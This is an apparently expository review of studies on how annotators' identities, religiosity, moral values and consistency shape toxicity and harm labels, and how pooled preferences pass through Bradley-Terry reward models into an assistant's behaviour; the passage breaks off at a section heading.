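People who belong to a targeted group might recognise insults and in-jokes that outsiders miss. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) tested this with three pools of US annotators: African Americans, LGBTQ people and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments. A third of the comments mentioned Black people, a third LGBTQ people and a third neither.

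The table gives each group's odds of applying a label compared with the control pool. The paper reports the ratios the other way round.

| Label | African American annotators | LGBTQ annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Identity attack | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Profanity | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 |

The differences are tiny except for threats, which were rare. This may be partly because of how annotators were chosen. A recruitment company gave candidates 50 test questions, explained any they got wrong and selected the highest scorers. The test left out ambiguous examples about the two groups, but it still favoured people who shared the researchers' general idea of toxicity.

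The averages also hide disagreements in both directions. For about 12% of comments, a group's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. One sarcastic comment mocked a double standard by saying a man was "not brown enough" to be labelled a terrorist. All five control annotators called it toxic, but none of the African American annotators did. The reverse happened with a comment complaining that a news story had left out that a killer was black and the victims were white. Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the hundred comments with the largest differences, so they are not typical.

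Goyal and colleagues argue that the choice of annotators matters most for comments about identity. Such comments made up 71% of those with large disagreements and about 49% of those with none. But they deliberately filled two thirds of the dataset with comments about the two groups, so 71% is only a little more than one would expect. The 12% figure also lacks a baseline. Averages of five ratings can differ by a point by chance, and comparing two random halves of a larger control pool would show how often this happens.

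They then trained a separate classifier on each pool's labels and measured its performance with AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random non-toxic one. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, the classifier trained on LGBTQ annotators' labels scored 0.792, the control classifier 0.746 and the one trained on African Americans' labels 0.709. On ordinary news comments the order was reversed, with the classifier trained on African Americans' labels at 0.914 and the one trained on LGBTQ annotators' labels at 0.869. Labels from a targeted group therefore do not reliably produce a better classifier, at least when it is tested against other people's labels.

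Members of the same group do not agree on when reclaimed slurs are hate speech. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 Black, LGBTQ and female annotators about 300 texts, mostly tweets, that contained the n-word, a homophobic slur or the word "bitch". Each annotator labelled only texts with a slur that their own community had reclaimed. They said whether a moderation system should report each text as hate speech, first assuming that its author belonged to the group and then assuming the opposite.

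Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 when annotators imagined an author from the group. When they imagined an outsider, it was about 0.25 for the homophobic slur and "bitch", and −0.06 for the n-word. The last figure may be misleading, because alpha corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If nearly everyone wanted to report nearly every text in which an outsider used the n-word, alpha could be close to zero even though people mostly agreed.

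Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest why members of a group might disagree. One trans participant did not feel entitled to the homophobic slur and thought gay men had a better claim to it. Others had grown up outside the United States, in places where some of the words have different meanings. Chance and colleagues recruited through organisations for AI researchers, so their annotators probably differ from most Black, LGBTQ or female social media users. Even so, their disagreement makes it unsafe to treat one member's label as the community's view.

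### Moral values and the effect of religiosity

Moral values might explain why religious annotators flag more text, but Kumar and colleagues did not measure them. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues did, in 4,309 people from 21 countries. Each participant rated 40 English comments for offensiveness and then answered 36 questions about six moral concerns: care (avoiding harm to others), equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity ("avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination and degradation").

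Participants in Arab countries gave the highest average ratings of any region, 1.19, and those in Oceania and East Asia gave the lowest, 0.80. Regional differences remained even when participants received a definition of offensive language. But differences between individuals accounted for far more of the variation in ratings (39.5%) than differences between countries (2.9%) or regions (0.7%).

Davani and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups another trait explains. Concerns about care and purity were both statistically significant mediators of the regional differences, but the estimates were small, at 0.034 points for care and 0.007 for purity. The analysis also cannot show that these concerns caused the differences, because the study did not vary participants' values and asked the moral questions after the ratings.

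Participants who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points higher, and those who scored one point above it on purity rated them 0.05 points higher. The estimated effect of a country's average care score was larger, at 0.27, but with only 21 countries it was too uncertain to be statistically significant. The care results therefore do not really support Davani and colleagues' conclusion that individual values matter more than a country's average values.

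The regional comparison has another weakness. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the dataset, reports that participants could say they did not understand a comment. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia. It seems unlikely that Americans and Australians understood English comments less well. They may have been more willing to admit confusion, in which case more of the ratings from other regions are guesses.

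Purity probably doesn't explain most of why devout annotators flag more. For it to do so, devout people would need to score higher on purity, and purity would need to raise their ratings a lot. Davani and colleagues did not test the first condition, since their analyses do not include religiosity, and their results suggest that the second is false. They found that one point of purity is associated with a difference of about 4% of a standard deviation in ratings. Kumar and colleagues' odds ratio of 1.84 for very religious annotators corresponds to roughly a third of a standard deviation on the scale underlying a logistic regression. Even if very religious annotators scored two points higher on the five-point purity scale, a very large gap, purity would explain only about a quarter of the effect.

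This comparison is crude because the studies asked different questions in different countries. Short questionnaires also measure purity imprecisely, which makes its effect look smaller. Still, purity probably explains only a small part of the religious difference. Traditionalism may also explain some of it, because it includes self-restraint and respect for elders and predicts stricter labels on swearing. But it would not easily explain why the religious difference in Kumar and colleagues' survey was larger for threats than for profanity.

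### Whose judgements does Perspective match?

These differences between annotators matter more if they also appear in the software that platforms use. In October 2021, Sap and colleagues obtained Perspective scores for their 571 posts. They split annotators into two groups on each trait and checked which group's ratings correlated more closely with the scores.

For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of annotators who scored low (0.17), though the p-value for the difference (0.056) was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. For posts in African American English (AAE), the scores matched white annotators' racism ratings slightly better than Black annotators' (a difference of 0.08, p = 0.07). The evidence was stronger for language purism (0.14, p = 0.003) and for women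 compared with men (0.22, p < 0.001).

The borderline results deserve little weight on their own. Sap and colleagues made 80 comparisons of this kind, and chance alone would produce about eight with a p-value below 0.1. They found 20, so Perspective probably matches some annotators better than others, but it is hard to know which of the 20 differences are real.

They also concluded that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as annotators with racist beliefs do. A correlation can't establish that, because it would stay the same if every Perspective score were 0.2 higher. The difference in correlation might also come from how the other annotators used the scale. If people who rejected racist beliefs rated nearly every anti-Black post as very racist, their ratings would vary too little to correlate strongly with Perspective's scores.

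For each text, Chance and colleagues subtracted Perspective's score for identity attacks from the share of annotators who would report it. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.14 if annotators assumed the author was not Black and 0.42 if they assumed the author was. The gap for "bitch" was small whoever the author was. Perspective never scored a text with the n-word below 0.40, even one that paraphrased song lyrics. It also gave a high score to a tweet about smoking that used the British slang word for cigarettes. Perspective receives only the text, so it gives a sentence the same score regardless of the author. Adding the author's identity might reduce these errors, but Chance and colleagues oppose predicting it because that would support surveillance.

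Davani and colleagues found that Perspective's scores matched the majority verdicts of annotators in Latin America and Arab countries most closely, and those of annotators in Oceania and East Asia least closely. Its scores also matched the labels of individual annotators slightly better when they cared more about avoiding harm, but their concern for purity made no significant difference. A religious slant that worked through purity would therefore be hard to find in Perspective's scores.

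### Predicting how opponents would label

If annotators could accurately predict how other groups would label a comment, developers could recruit fewer people from each group. In vicarious annotation, people give their own label for a text and then predict how members of another group would label it. Weerasooriya and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and used it on 2,338 YouTube comments about videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC.

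Pandita and colleagues measured how well these predictions matched the other group's own labels. The table uses Krippendorff's alpha for agreement within a party and a similar measure for agreement between groups.

| Compared with the party's own labels | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Other members of the party | 0.176 | 0.139 |
| Independents' predictions | 0.183 | 0.163 |
| The opposing party's predictions | 0.140 | 0.127 |
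| Everyone outside the party, labelling for themselves | 0.148 | 0.154 |

Trying to predict the other party's labels did not help Democrats or Republicans match them. Their predictions matched those labels slightly less well than outsiders' own opinions did. This comparison is a little unfair, because the outsiders in the last row include independents, who agreed more with both parties. Independents were the best predictors, and their guesses matched each party's labels at least as well as the party's members matched each other.

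Agreement within each party is low, which limits how accurate any prediction of its members' labels can be. One comment about abortions and Covid deaths ended with "Fricking Dems". All the independents who labelled it found it offensive, as did 78% of the Republicans but only 66% of the Democrats. Anyone who expected Democrats to take more offence than Republicans because the comment attacked their party would have been wrong. Republicans also agreed with each other more when predicting Democrats' labels (0.164) than when giving their own (0.139), perhaps because they shared a stereotype of what offends Democrats.

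## How much disagreement do annotators' traits explain?

Annotators' traits explain only a small part of their disagreement. In one American dataset, demographic and psychological traits together accounted for 2.3% of the variation in ratings of harm. A person's labels on other texts predict how they will label a new one much better than their age, gender or race does. But a trait that barely helps to predict one person's label can still change many labels in a dataset if enough annotators share it.

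### Group averages and individual labels

Very religious Americans flag more comments on average than non-religious ones, but someone's religiosity may still be a poor guide to how they will label a comment. Assuming that a group's average describes its individual members is called the ecological fallacy.

The odds ratio of 1.84 from Kumar and colleagues' survey shows how much a trait's effect on labels can differ from the share of disagreement it explains. The table uses a hypothetical pool of annotators, half very religious and half non-religious, and two comments. If non-religious annotators flag the contested comment 40% of the time and the mild one 10% of the time, the odds ratio implies rates of 55% and 17% for very religious annotators.

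| | Contested comment | Mild comment |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess about a label is right, religiosity unknown | 52.5% | 86.5% |
| Best guess is right, religiosity known | 57.5% | 86.5% |
| Share of variation in labels that religiosity explains | 2.3% | 1.0% |

Knowing an annotator's religiosity doesn't help predict their label for the mild comment, because "not toxic" is the best guess for everyone. For the contested comment, it raises the accuracy of the guess by five percentage points. But taking a majority vote of five annotators nearly doubles the gap between the two groups on such a comment, so a trait can explain about 2% of the variation in individual labels and still matter a great deal to whoever recruits the annotators.

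### Traits and prompts in PluriHarms

In most toxicity datasets, different people rate different texts, so it is hard to tell whether a high score reflects a strict annotator or a toxic text. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having 100 Americans rate the same 150 prompts that a user might send to a chatbot. Annotators scored each prompt from 0 (a question about the weather) to 100 (a request for help with child trafficking). The researchers chose many borderline prompts, such as a question about which objects appear most often in academic papers on self-harm.

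Annotators' traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, and 6.9% once the regression included combinations of traits, such as education with empathy. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, explained 27.3%. Men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower harm ratings, while people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ones. The traits that the method selected did not include how important religion was to the annotator.

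That result is weak evidence against an effect of religiosity. Conservative annotators in this sample were also more religious, and when two traits overlap, the selection method tends to keep one and drop the other. A sample of a hundred people is small for separating the effects of the two traits. Judging whether a request to a chatbot is harmful is also a different task from judging whether a comment is toxic.

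The 6.9% may be too high, because the model used 24 predictors to describe only 100 annotators. Even 24 random numbers per person would, on average, explain about a quarter of the variation in 100 people's average ratings. The regression also gave each prompt its own baseline but not each annotator, so it treated one person's 150 ratings as 150 independent pieces of evidence. This makes the effects of individual traits look more statistically certain than they are.

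Li and colleagues point out that traits could never have explained much of the total variation in ratings, because most of it comes from differences between prompts. This is fair, but it doesn't make the traits more useful for predicting a rating.

### Groups against individuals

If group membership carried a lot of information about labels, a classifier should predict them better when given an annotator's group. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using part of Kumar and colleagues' data, with 5,002 annotators and 111,780 labels. Their basic model had one shared language model and a separate small layer for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. A second version added a layer for each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. For a third, they kept the group layers but randomly shuffled the annotators among the groups.

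The shuffled version is a control for model size, since extra layers might improve a model just by making it bigger. If that is their only effect, false groups will work as well as real ones. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for toxic and non-toxic labels, where 100 is perfect.

| Annotators | No groups | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
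| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.72 | 66.63 | 66.92 |
| Non-binary | 56.33 | 56.80 | 58.00 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the results for education and sexual orientation were similar. However, every version had already seen about 17 labels from each annotator. The experiment shows that knowing an annotator's group has no noticeable benefit when those labels are available, but it didn't test whether it would help without them. The researchers also left out religion and politics, although the survey had asked about both.

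In *Beyond Demographics*, a follow-up that dealt with the missing record, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, to predict each person's rating from the text alone, the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus the annotator's ID number. The trained model had the same design as many reward models.

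For annotators whose other ratings the model had seen, demographics improved predictions a little in all five tasks, and the ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number made no real difference. For new annotators, demographics hardly helped.

These results look contradictory, since a real link between, say, age and offence should carry over to new people. Orlikowski and colleagues explain them by looking at whose ratings had become easier to predict. The gains came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of traits. For example, the offensiveness dataset has only one Asian man aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree, so the model can identify him from his demographic description and learn his personal habits. It can't do this for the 17 white women in their fifties with a college degree, who all share one description, and the gains largely disappeared for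 them.

This test could still have missed a real group effect. For offensiveness, the model was trained on ratings from only 183 annotators and tested on 53 others, and an effect that explains 2% of the variation would be hard to learn from so few people. The model also wasn't given annotators' religion, politics or attitudes, because the researchers used only the four traits that all five datasets record. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with the opposite result, in which Fleisig and colleagues found that demographics improved predictions and ID numbers made them worse.

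PluriHarms provides evidence that data about the individual improves predictions. Given 100 ratings by one person, the language model GPT-4.1 predicted that person's other 50 ratings with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 points when it was given everyone's average ratings instead. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues found that personal toxicity cut-offs helped much more than cut-offs for religious groups.

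### Measuring whether a split follows group lines

Besides predicting labels, researchers can look for group differences by finding texts that divide annotators into camps and checking whether the camps match a trait. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, do this with a measure of polarization that distinguishes a split into camps from an ordinary spread of opinion.

The score is based on how many annotators gave each answer. If opinion has a single centre, these counts only fall or stay level as answers get further from the most common one in either direction. If the counts rise again, there is a second cluster of opinion. The score is the largest such rise divided by the number of annotators who gave the most common answer.

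Five ratings of 0, 0, 0, 4 and 4 give counts of 3, 0, 0, 0 and 2 for the answers 0 to 4. The peak is 3 and the largest rise moving away from it is 2, so polarization is 2/3, or 0.67. Annotators who give ratings of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3 also disagree, but their polarization is 0 because the counts never rise moving away from the peak.

Next, the researchers asked whether any grouping of annotators could explain each text's polarization. They tried every group of three or more annotators, or 1,000 random groups when there were too many to try. If even the most united group was polarized, they called the remaining polarization "inherent polarization", because no known or unknown trait of those annotators could explain it. They found it in Kumar and colleagues' survey and Sap and colleagues' posts. They found none in the two parts of DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations that people rated for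 safety. One part has 350 conversations with 123 annotators each, and the other has 990 with about 73 each.

This contrast probably reflects the design of the datasets more than the nature of the disagreement. With 123 annotators and three possible answers (yes, unsure and no), at least 41 people must give the same answer, so there is always a group whose members agree, even if they have nothing else in common. With five annotators and a five-point scale, the published formula leaves a remainder only if two people choose one of the ratings 0, 2 and 4, two choose another and one chooses the third. Five people answering at random would split this way about 3% of the time. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos describe inherent polarization as common in the datasets with few annotators, so their calculation may have differed from the formula. Either way, a remainder among five people is poor evidence that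 a disagreement has no social cause.

To link polarization to a particular group, they compare the polarization inside that group with what random groups of the same size would show:

score = (polarization within the group − polarization expected in random groups) ÷ (1 − polarization expected in random groups)

They average each part over many texts. In the American survey, the scores rose steadily with religiosity. They were −0.107 for people who called religion "not important", −0.071 and 0.021 for the two groups in between, and 0.060 for those who called it "very important". Only the −0.107 score was statistically significant. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that differences are stronger between groups that are further apart, such as irreligious and very religious annotators.

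The trend is suggestive, but it is weaker than that, because four random numbers would come out in order, rising or falling, one time in twelve. The researchers also interpret a negative score as meaning that non-religious annotators disagreed among themselves more than random groups did, but their formula implies that they disagreed less. Under either reading, the score measures disagreement within a group, not between religious and non-religious annotators.

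Scores for race were also unstable. The score for Black annotators was −0.043 in the smaller part of DICES and 0.091 in the larger one, both statistically significant. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that about 20 annotators per text are enough for a reasonably reliable score, while Kumar and colleagues had five.

### Who reads what

A trait may have no effect on the average label but a clear effect on labels for particular kinds of text, as political leaning does for swearing and racism. Maurer and colleagues searched four datasets of harmful language for such combinations of trait and text. They measured more than 300 features of the texts, from sentence length to the number of slurs, and up to 19 characteristics of the annotators. They gave each text and each annotator a separate baseline, as in their reanalysis of Kumar and colleagues' ratings.

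In two of the datasets, no annotator trait had a clear effect on its own. Features of the text, such as negative or hateful words, made up five of the seven surviving effects in a set of 1,500 Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, and 11 of the 15 in a hate speech dataset. An earlier analysis of the Reddit comments had found effects of annotators' demographics. Maurer and colleagues think these may have disappeared because their own analysis gave each annotator a separate baseline. Without one, a few unusually strict annotators can make their whole group look strict.

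Older annotators reacted more strongly than younger ones to hateful words in the Reddit comments. In the hate speech dataset, the age difference depended on politics. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals.

The number of surviving effects doesn't fairly compare the influence of texts and annotators, because the researchers tested many more features of the texts. The results also don't transfer well to D3CODE, Davani and colleagues' international dataset, where no feature of the texts survived on its own but annotators' concern about harm to others did. When Maurer and colleagues split the D3CODE annotators into two random halves with a similar demographic make-up and repeated the analysis on each, only about half of the effects appeared in both. Any single finding on who is stricter about what may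 therefore disappear when the annotators are replaced with similar people.

### Answers without a preference behind them

Some of the variation that traits don't explain may not reflect anybody's views. Ghafouri and colleagues borrow the term "non-attitude" from research on opinion polls, where people often answer questions they have no opinion about. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, one annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, a spread that the annotator's beliefs probably don't explain.

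The researchers distinguish non-attitudes from preferences that people construct on the spot. One annotator scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced once and evasive the other time. Of 44 cases in which someone gave an identical reply clearly different scores, the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These were their own judgements, and they looked only at inconsistent scores, so the 25 cases are weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are.

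PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the researchers compared each annotator's ratings of prompts with nearly the same meaning. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. But the reworded version scored 15 points lower on average across all annotators. Random answers would not lower the average like that, so many annotators may have seen a difference in meaning that the researchers did not.

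Annotators' inconsistency limits how much any trait can explain. Earlier work on other language tasks found that people contradict their own previous answers about a quarter of the time. If toxicity annotators do the same, even a complete description of an annotator could not predict all of that person's labels.

### Would removing inconsistent annotators remove a minority's view?

Developers could respond by dropping inconsistent annotators. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues simulate panels of five and find that keeping only the more consistent half of the annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or 11.3%. Their headline figure is 18.6%, but it seems to combine this filter with the opposite one, since keeping only the less consistent half flipped 11 verdicts and the two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%. Some of the 17 verdicts would also flip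 if developers kept a random half, so a comparison with random halves would show how much consistency itself matters.

Less consistent annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. Filtering them out therefore removes many of the more permissive annotators.

In an invented example, 35 of 100 annotators consider a prompt harmless, and 25 of those 35 are in the less consistent half. Filtering out that half leaves 50 annotators, of whom 10 consider the prompt harmless, so the minority shrinks from 35% to 20%. The chance that a random panel of five returns a "harmless" majority falls from about 24% to 6%. The filter improves the data if the 25 answered carelessly, but if they meant their answers, it removes most of the people who held a real minority view.

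The researchers' measure of inconsistency makes these cases hard to tell apart. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and checked how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with random sets of that person's ratings. For example, two annotators might rate five self-harm prompts that range from a mild question to a dangerous request. One gives all five a 90, and the other gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If both use the whole scale elsewhere, the first looks consistent and the second looks almost random, even though the second may have read the prompts more carefully. A filter based on this measure can therefore favour people who react to a topic over people who judge each request.

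There is less reason to fear that filtering out inconsistent annotators would remove religious annotators in particular. Neither the importance of religion nor political views clearly predicted inconsistency among the 97 annotators in the analysis. The estimate for religion was close to zero (0.010, standard error 0.016), but a sample of this size can't rule out a modest link. Religious and political groups might therefore keep roughly their original shares of the pool while filtering removes the permissive members of each group. Comparing only demographics before and after filtering would miss that change.

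Repeating identical items is a safer test. An annotator with an unusual opinion passes by giving the same answer twice, while one who scores "Hello" as 10 and then 100 fails. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that annotators don't answer from memory. Repeating 5% of a 10,000-label job at $0.50 per label would add $250 to the $5,000 budget. Developers could then compare how often each opinion appears before and after they remove any annotators.

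### Tired or distressed annotators

Annotators' judgements may also shift with their state of mind while they work. Maurer and colleagues list mood and brief distractions among the influences they could not measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stressful working conditions could push many annotators' choices in the same direction. For example, someone who has spent weeks reviewing violent material might start to prefer replies that offer comfort quickly.

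Whether this matters depends on whether the shifts go in the same direction. If annotators choose a comforting reply over a plain one 50% of the time when rested and 70% of the time when strained, and 40% of the labels come from strained people, the dataset will show a 58% preference for comfort. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only make the 58% more precise. If strain instead pushed people towards and away from comfort equally, the shifts would cancel out in a large dataset.

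Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have not measured the effect. Much of the public evidence on strain comes from content moderators, whose work differs from comparing chatbot replies. Still, a temporary state could easily be mistaken for a lasting trait. If the religious annotators in a pool mostly worked night shifts and the others worked days, the effects of tiredness could look like effects of religion. Having the same people label at different times of day would help separate the two.

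## How do divided labels enter a reward model?

Divided labels enter a reward model mainly through people's choices between replies. Training turns those choices into one score for each reply. The score depends on what share of all annotators prefer that reply, so a pool with more devout annotators can produce different scores for every user's assistant to learn from. Toxicity classifiers and AI judges also bring values into training. Developers used all three sources in 2025 and 2026.

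### Toxicity classifiers

Developers often use toxicity classifiers to remove text from a base model's training data, and a reward model built on that base model inherits the gaps. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that filtered training data with Perspective, and Google and DeepMind have also reported doing so.

Outsiders can't tell how common this is. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models. The reports on Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Yi-Lightning describe toxicity classifiers, but those on ten other models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, don't mention any filter for harmful text. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a newer open model, lists toxic content among the material removed by its developers.

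Jigsaw's labels will remain in use after Perspective closes. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on labelled comments that Jigsaw released for three competitions. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit that uses Detoxify to clean the examples for later stages of training. In its sample settings, the toolkit accepts a text if the highest of six toxicity scores is below 0.1 and rejects it if that score is above 0.5. It can send texts that score in between to a language model to assess.

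Filtering probably has a small effect on a base model's general opinions, because it removes so little text. Stranisci and Hardmeier tried several filters on web pages and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. A classifier trained on Jigsaw's labels removed 0.3% of mentions of men and 0.7% to 0.9% of mentions of women, while Perspective removed about 0.1% for every group. The effect could be larger for a dialect or a kind of slang that is already rare.

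Annotators aren't responsible for everything that filters remove, either. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Of those that mentioned Central Americans, a list of sexual words flagged 99.3%, while a classifier trained on Jigsaw's labels flagged 8.1%. The word list doesn't use annotators' labels, so their religion or politics can't explain its mistakes. Two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they judged, but the researchers had chosen many of these because the systems disagreed on them.

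A classifier influences a model more directly when its score is the reward, as the hate-speech classifier's score was for GPT-Neo. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) tests a related method that leaves the main model unchanged. A small reward model that scores non-toxic text higher adjusts the odds of each possible next word as the main model generates text. According to *Optimus* (2025), Meta trained a separate reward model for safety for Llama 2-Chat, an older assistant.

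Combining several safety models may not correct their mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (November 2026) studied safety models that act as judges and supply the reward in training, and found that they share a blind spot. It therefore recommends audits that don't rely on the judges.

### Human comparisons and the people who make them

Developers still train reward models on people's judgements of which reply is more harmful. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) trained its reward model partly on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safety preferences. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) graded replies with an older reward model, whose training data included Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset from 2022. Annotators' choices can thus influence research for years.

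InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, is an unusually well-documented case of how a developer chose its annotators. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. One part asked candidates to flag "sensitive" text, meaning anything that could cause strong negative feelings, whether toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political. The researchers had labelled the same texts and used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off. They also considered how candidates ranked replies, how well they answered sensitive requests, and which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge.

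A test like this can change a pool a lot even if the candidates differ only slightly. Suppose, as an invented example, that it has 40 items, and that people in one group agree with the researchers 80% of the time and people in another 70%. With a strict cut-off at 75%, about 84% of the first group would pass but only 31% of the second. If the two groups of candidates were the same size, the second would make up 27% of those who passed. Nobody knows whether religious candidates agreed with OpenAI's researchers more or less often than others did.

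OpenAI surveyed its labelers about gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not religion or politics, and only 19 people responded. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The Philippines is mostly Catholic and Bangladesh mostly Muslim, so the pool may have included many religious people, but nationality doesn't reliably indicate an individual's faith.

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their reward model had learned only its own annotators' preferences. They split the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward model predicted 69.6% of the left-out group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups it was trained on. But all five groups had passed the same screening test. Only about 7% of the training prompts contained sensitive content, so even a deep disagreement over offensive replies would barely have changed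 these averages.

OpenAI's instructions for labelling training data also limited how much offence could affect the labels, because they told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above harmlessness. A labeller who disliked a rude joke about a priest was therefore supposed to choose it if it served the user better.

### One score for everybody

InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine replies to each request, and the researchers turned every ranking into pairs. They trained the reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. If replies A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is

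P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Training adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty, called the loss, for each choice:

loss = −log(predicted chance of the choice the annotator made)

The loss is close to zero if the model was confident and right, and large if it was confident and wrong. Now suppose that a share p of the whole pool prefers A. The average loss is then

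−p log P − (1 − p) log(1 − P)

As the gap between the scores grows, this average changes at a rate of P − p. It is therefore lowest when P equals p, which means that the best prediction is simply the pooled preference rate. The gap that produces it is

r_A − r_B = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

This formula doesn't include who preferred what. If 60% of the pool prefers A, the gap is 0.41, whether everyone leans slightly towards A or 60% of people love it and the rest hate it.

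The derivation assumes many judgements of the same pair, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons received only one. Training on a single choice alone would push the gap towards infinity, because a more confident prediction of that choice always lowers the loss. A reward model gives moderate scores because it has to fit thousands of similar pairs at once, and annotators made the opposite choice in some of them.

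Taking a majority vote before training makes the scores more extreme. If 59% of a large pool prefers A-like replies and five random annotators vote on each pair, the A-like reply wins the majority in about 67% of pairs. The reward model then fits 67% instead of 59%.

### How a small change in the pool can change the assistant

Suppose 80% of secular annotators but only 10% of very religious ones prefer reply A, the rude joke, to reply B, the joke about a parrot. If 30% of the pool is very religious and the rest is secular, the share that prefers A is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10%, or 59%. If half the pool is very religious, the share falls to 45%.

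The effect on the assistant depends on how strongly training pursues the reward. Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty when the assistant moves away from the reference model, the version they started from. A number called beta sets the strength of this penalty. Leaving aside other terms in their objective, the best possible assistant follows the rule

chance of a reply ∝ reference model's chance × e^(reward ÷ beta)

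With two replies, this multiplies the starting odds of A by e^((r_A − r_B) ÷ beta). The score gap is the logarithm of the pooled odds, so the multiplier equals the pooled odds raised to the power 1/beta. If beta is 1 and the reference model writes A and B equally often, the assistant copies the pool and writes A 59% of the time. If beta is 0.1, it raises the pooled odds to the tenth power:

| Very religious share of the pool | Annotators who prefer A | Score gap | A's share of the assistant's replies (beta 0.1) |
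|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 59% | 0.36 | 97% |
| 40% | 52% | 0.08 | 69% |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| 100% | 10% | −2.20 | under 0.1% |

Between the second and fourth rows, the pooled rate falls by 14 percentage points and A's share falls by 85 points. The tipping point comes when 43% of the pool is very religious. In the 30% pool, people who object to the joke are served almost as badly as if no objectors had taken part.

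The invented rates of 80% and 10% are much further apart than the measured difference in toxicity ratings. The example can be redone with Kumar and colleagues' odds ratio of 1.84, assuming it applies to choices as well as ratings, which nobody has shown. If 55% of secular annotators prefer A, about 40% of very religious ones would. Increasing the religious share of the pool from 30% to 50% then lowers A's share from 55% to 27%. The change is still large, but only because opinion was so evenly divided, as with majority votes on comments.

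The example is heavily simplified. It treats each choice as a real preference, an assumption that Ghafouri and colleagues dispute, and ignores length, accuracy and other factors that might decide between two replies. It also leaves out the errors a reward model makes and the many other replies an assistant could give.

The result also depends on the reference model's starting odds. If it wrote B nine times as often as A, A's share would be 81% with the first pool and 1% with the second. Training also usually stops before it reaches the optimum. InstructGPT used a beta of 0.02. At the optimum for that beta, the assistant would write A only about once in 23,000 replies with the half-religious pool, but nothing suggests that InstructGPT's training came close to its optimum.

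### More than two replies

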